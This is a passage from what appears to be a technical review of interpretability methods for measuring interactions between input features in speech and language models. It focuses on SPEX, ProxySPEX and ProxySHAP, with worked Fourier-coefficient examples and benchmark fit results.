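### Where speech transformers keep context

A speech model can also store information about neighbouring sounds in a largely additive form. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that the vector for a single frame contains information about the previous, current and next phones. For example, the directions for voicing in the current phone and voicing in the previous phone are nearly at right angles, so both can be present in the vector and can still be told apart. In WavLM,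 a model related to wav2vec 2.0, these components changed at phone boundaries instead of after a fixed time. The evidence for wav2vec 2.0 was weaker.

If a vector is the sum of one component for each phone, the phones do not interact in it, even though all of them are present. They could still interact when the model computes the components or when later layers use them. A low interaction score therefore does not prove that a model ignores context.

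These models mostly use nearby context. Meng and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each frame affect the vectors at other positions. In wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and a similar model, HuBERT, the influence was highest at the frame itself and fell quickly on both sides. When they limited HuBERT to 400 ms of future audio, a classifier trained on its vectors misidentified 12.5 per cent of phones, compared with 11.9 per cent when HuBERT had the whole recording. These results support looking for interactions near a boundary, but they do not show that coarticulation causes those interactions.

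A speech recogniser sometimes needs information from another word to choose the right spelling. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so the recogniser has to use a word such as "les", the plural "the", to tell them apart. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings containing such homophones, all of which the tested models had transcribed correctly. The grammar determines in advance which word should matter, so the researchers had a clearer standard than the expected difference between vowels and consonants.

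Silencing the cue word made recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 much less confident in the correct spelling. Some of that drop may come from the sudden gap in the audio, since the cue is often right beside the noun, and the researchers did not silence an unrelated word for comparison. However, a separate measure of how much the cue contributed to the noun's vector rose in the middle layers of the trained model but not in an untrained one.

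Whisper has a separate decoder that writes the text word by word. The model's confidence hardly changed when the researchers silenced "les" in the audio, but it fell sharply when they hid the written "les" from the decoder. An experiment that measured interactions only between pieces of audio would miss this dependence, because the decoder gets the cue from the text it has already written.

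## Finding interactions in long texts

The experiments on grammar and idioms used short inputs. Jumelet and Zuidema left out sentences of more than 14 tokens, and Singhvi and colleagues truncated theirs after 20 tokens. A film review has hundreds of words, and words that affect one another can be paragraphs apart.

Interactions are hard to find in long texts because there are so many possible groups of words. Among n words, the number of groups of up to d words grows roughly as nᵈ. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and about 8 trillion groups of five. STII and Faith-Shap score every group up to the chosen size, so even storing the results soon becomes impossible. Computing exact scores is harder still. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the formula for Faith-Shap needs the model's output for every subset of the features.

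Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that existing benchmarks for interaction methods cover at most 20 features. Their method, Spectral Explainer (SPEX), handles about 1,000. It assumes that only a few groups of features matter and searches for those without listing the rest.

The SPEX paper uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the sentiment score from positive to negative. Additive methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while SPEX identifies the double negative "never fails" as a unit.

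### The Fourier expansion

SPEX describes a text with some words masked as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a masked one. (Kang and colleagues also define the digits the other way round, but their conversion formulas give the right signs only with this version.) The model's output is then a function of n binary digits, and any such function is a sum of Fourier coefficients F(T), one for each group of words T:

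v(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × F(T)

A coefficient counts with a minus sign if an odd number of its words are present, and with a plus sign otherwise. To calculate a coefficient, one averages the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks with the same signs:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over all S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × v(S)

In the earlier "never fails" game, the outputs were 0 for neither word, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 2 for both. The four coefficients are

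| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No words | (0 − 1 − 2 + 2) / 4 | −0.25 |
| "Never" | (0 + 1 − 2 − 2) / 4 | −0.75 |
| "Fails" | (0 − 1 + 2 − 2) / 4 | −0.25 |
| Both words | (0 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 | 1.25 |

When both words are present, the single-word coefficients change sign and the output is −0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, as expected.

Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| turns it into a Banzhaf interaction index, which resembles the Shapley interaction index but gives equal weight to every set of other words. For the pair, the result is 4 × 1.25 = 5, the interaction calculated earlier. For the single words, the results are 1.5 and 0.5. These are the Banzhaf values, and they equal the Shapley values here because there are only two words.

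Möbius coefficients describe the same function but are more sensitive to noise. The Möbius coefficient of five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs. If each output has an independent error of about 0.1, the coefficient has an error of about 0.57. Fourier coefficients are averages, so the errors tend to cancel. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason.

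### Evidence that few coefficients matter

In film reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX used an average of 114 coefficients, fewer than one per word, and still predicted the model's response to masking fairly well. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it used 82. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that most interactions in language models are close to zero.

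For reviews of only 8 to 15 words, however, SPEX used an average of 370 coefficients, or 37 per cent of all the possible ones, although many may be small. The low counts for long texts also partly result from how SPEX searches. It can only identify a coefficient that stands out from others, so it would miss many if thousands were important. Its accuracy fell as the reviews got longer, as we would expect if it missed more of the important coefficients.

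### Masks designed as a code

SPEX first gives each word a random label of eight binary digits. A group's label has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members' labels have a 1. There are only 256 possible labels, so a huge number of groups share each one.

SPEX then runs the model on 256 masks based on these labels. From the outputs, it calculates 256 sums, each the total of the coefficients of all the groups with one label. If only one of those coefficients is large, the sum is close to its value but doesn't show which group it belongs to.

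To find out, it flips a chosen set of words in every mask, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words.

Suppose we number the words of "Her acting never fails to impress" in binary, from 001 for "Her" to 110 for "impress", so that "never" is 011. Flipping the words with a 1 in the first digit ("fails", "to" and "impress") doesn't change the sign of the coefficient for "never". Flipping those with a 1 in the middle digit ("acting", "never" and "impress") reverses the sign, as does flipping those with a 1 in the last digit ("Her", "never" and "to"). Writing 0 for no change and 1 for a reversal gives 011, the number for "never".

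Three flips can identify any single word in this sentence but not a pair, because different pairs can give the same result. "Never" and "fails" give 111, as do "Her" and "impress" or "acting" and "to". SPEX therefore uses more flips, which it takes from a BCH code. Engineers use these codes to recover digital messages after noise has corrupted some digits. In SPEX, the message is the list of words in the group, and the noise comes from smaller coefficients with the same label.

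Identifying groups of up to t words takes about t × log₂(n) flips. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, which guarantees that basic decoding works if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5. The guarantee therefore allows three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX also uses a refined decoder that accounts for how clear each sign is.

The algorithm uses three independent sets of labels. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it, which may leave another coefficient as the only large one in its sum. It repeats this until it finds no more coefficients.

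### The number of model runs

The number of runs is approximately

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂(n)

where C is the number of sets of labels and b is the number of digits in a label. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,300. The published figure for 1,000 words is 43,008, because the code needs 55 flips and SPEX also runs the unflipped masks (3 × 256 × 56). All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can take place in parallel.

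For short sentences, trying every mask takes fewer runs than SPEX. "Her acting never fails to impress" has only 64 possible masks. At these settings, SPEX takes 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 words, so it saves runs only when the text has at least 15 words. For the 20-token sentences in the GPT-2 study, it would replace 1,048,576 runs with 21,504.

### Film reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, mostly from IMDB, using a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They also used 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding numbers in a passage. For both datasets, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small autoregressive model, and measured the probability of its original answer when part of the text was masked. The features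 were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

For each text, they compared the predictions of every explanation with the model's outputs on 10,000 random masks. They measured the fit as

R² = 1 − Σ (prediction − output)² / Σ (output − average output)²

An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The "best additive" column below gives the higher of the LIME and Banzhaf scores. The two were nearly equal except on HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, where LIME scored 0.39 and the Banzhaf values 0.49. The last column gives the best result from a method that lists all groups up to a chosen size.

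| Text | Length | SPEX | Best additive | Shapley values | Best method that lists all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – |
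| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

SPEX fitted better than the additive methods at every length. On film reviews of 16 to 31 words, a method that listed all groups of up to three words did slightly better than SPEX, although SPEX beat all other methods on film reviews according to one caption. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when methods that list all such groups become too slow.

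Shapley values can still be useful despite their negative R² scores. In the "never fails" game, they predict outputs of 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2, while the true outputs are 0, −1, −2 and 2, so R² is −0.43. Keeping the word scores of 1.5 and 0.5 but starting from −1.25 instead of 0 raises R² to 0.29, the highest any additive explanation can reach in this game. Shapley values have to match the outputs for the full text and the fully masked text, whereas the R² test mostly uses partly masked texts. With hundreds of words, errors in estimating the scores may also add up.

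The removal test used each explanation to choose the words or sentences whose removal would change the output most. For texts of 32 to 63 features, SPEX performed about as well on film reviews as methods that list all pairs, and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer texts, it beat the additive methods. Kang and colleagues present these results only as plots.

### Agreement with people

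For every HotpotQA question, annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer it. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest groups of sentences from each method and calculated the share of sentences in them that annotators had marked. Whatever the number of training masks, SPEX scored higher than two methods that list all groups of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences.

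The measure is more lenient than that example suggests. A group gets the top score if all its members are marked, even if it has only one member or omits another sentence that the answer requires. A high score therefore shows that a method found relevant sentences, but not that it found the right combinations. It also provides no information about grammar, because the features are whole sentences.

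Kang and colleagues also studied a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which the researchers take as a sign that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle.

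The small Llama model answered the same puzzle correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. One of its strong interactions involved the words "you haven't yet", from a closing remark that the reader has not stretched. Many words in that sentence also had negative effects individually. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, although the remark should make the right answer easier to see. This supports the finding that the sentence misled the model, but it does not test the interaction, because the deletion also removes the effects of the individual words.

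### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of words has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too.

To test the assumption, they took the k groups with the largest coefficients and scored each by the fraction of its subgroups with one word fewer that were also in the top k. Suppose the top four are the empty set, "never", "fails" and the pair "never" and "impress". Only one of the pair's two subgroups, "never", is in the list, so the pair scores 1/2. The others score 1, so the average is 7/8. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions, the average was always above 80 per cent.

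Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself, which limits the comparison with a parse tree, where small phrases form larger ones. Suppose the output is 1 only if "kick", "the" and "bucket" are all present, and 0 otherwise. No single word or pair has any effect on its own, so the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of all three words. The Fourier expansion has eight coefficients of size 1/8, one for every subset of the words, including the empty set. It is therefore perfectly hierarchical, even though the model responds only to the complete idiom.

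ProxySPEX runs the model on copies of the text with random words masked, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Each split in a tree checks for one word, so a tree that checks for "never" and then "fails" can represent the interaction between the two words.

The algorithm computes the Fourier coefficients of each tree from the bottom up. At each question, it combines the coefficients for the two possible answers. Half their sum is the coefficient without the word being asked about, and half their difference is the coefficient with it. In the "never fails" game, the coefficients for "fails" are 1 when "never" is absent and −1.5 when it is present. Half the sum is −0.25, the coefficient of "fails", and half the difference is 1.25, the coefficient of the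 pair. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in the film-review and image-caption tasks.

The SPEX formula is the right one for converting these coefficients into interactions, because the ProxySPEX appendix leaves out an exponent. The appendix gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2 × F(T) for groups of any size, which would turn the interaction of 5 into −2.5.

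Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good fit. It was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a larger model that compares images with text, partly because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX's fit was about 15 to 25 per cent better than that of LASSO, an additive method that sets the scores of unimportant features to 0, and it kept improving with more masks after LASSO's had stopped. The paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models for the question-answering tests, so it is unclear which produced those results.

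The tenfold reduction may not extend to longer texts. Butler and colleagues used between 2n × log₂(n) and 8n × log₂(n) masks on texts of up to 512 words. At 1,000 words, the lower number would be about 20,000 runs, nearly half of what SPEX uses with eight-digit labels.

Trees also work less well when the hierarchy is missing. The fitting algorithm chooses each split by how much it improves the prediction, so it may never split on a word that has no effect until several others are present or absent. In a simulation with ten random groups of five interacting features and no smaller interactions, gradient-boosted trees performed poorly.

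Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they switched off in different combinations while the model answered history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer explained more of the variation in accuracy in later layers than in earlier ones. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX rather than LASSO to choose which heads to remove. Additive scores for single heads, such as those in Fekete and Bjerva's study of grammar, miss these interactions.

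### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX calculates interactions from its trees, which only approximate the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and propose ProxySHAP, which can estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. ProxySHAP also calculates Shapley interactions directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients, which is much faster for deep trees.

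Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. But the correction is unreliable for long texts. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of up to three words in a 1,000-word text, that means far more than a million runs.

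For inputs of up to 25 features, they calculated exact interactions by trying every mask. For larger inputs, they used models whose structure allows a shortcut, such as decision trees, or artificial games with known interactions. Nobody can calculate a transformer's exact interactions on a long review, so researchers have to judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs.

### What the gap in fit means for language

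For reviews of 8 to 15 words, the best additive scores explain 84 per cent of the variation in the model's output and SPEX explains nearly all of it, so interactions account for about 16 per cent. For the longest reviews, additive scores explain 59 per cent, SPEX explains another 12 per cent, and 29 per cent remains unexplained. SPEX's smaller gain over additive scores in the longest reviews could mean that interactions matter less there or that SPEX finds fewer of them.

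Such a gap is evidence against treating additive scores as a full description of these models, but the models' use of grammar is only one possible cause. The best additive explanation has an R² of 2/3 if either "dull" or "boring" is enough for a negative label, and also if a label requires both "kick" and "bucket", so two redundant words leave the same gap as an idiom. Film reviews often repeat their verdict, so redundancy could account for much of the gap. Attention could also contribute, because Leemann and colleagues showed that its weighted averages are not additive even when the words form no phrase.

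Another problem is that each word has a 50 per cent chance of being masked, so about 95 per cent of the masks for a 1,000-word review keep between 469 and 531 words. Only one mask in eight keeps all of "kick the bucket", and only one in 64 keeps all of "Her acting never fails to impress". An explanation can therefore have a high R² on the masked texts and still be wrong about the original sentence.

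Kang and colleagues replaced masked words with a marker for unknown words. Such markers are rare in ordinary text, and a review with hundreds of them is unlike anything in the model's training data. Some of the measured interactions may therefore be the model's responses to the markers, as in Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket experiments.

SPEX has an advantage over Singhvi and colleagues' pairwise scores for research on idioms because it can search for groups of more than two words and keeps the sign of their effects. The pairwise scores had to divide the joint effect of "break a leg" among pairs of words.

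SPEX's short list of coefficients is a disadvantage for studying syntax. A text of 1,000 words in 50 sentences has 950 dependency links, but SPEX used an average of only 86 coefficients for reviews of 512 to 1,013 words. Most grammatically linked pairs would score 0, so there would be little to compare with the dependency trees. Researchers could instead mask words in one sentence at a time and leave the rest of the text intact. They would still have to compare word pairs that are the same distance apart.

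As of October 2026, no published study appeared to have used SPEX or ProxySPEX to investigate syntax, negation or idioms. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how language models handle "not", "no" and "n't", but it changes the models' hidden states instead of searching for interactions between words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) evaluates SPEX on HotpotQA and reports a fit 20 per cent better than that of additive methods. It also warns that complex interactions between words or phrases are hard to interpret and do not directly match existing sources of knowledge.
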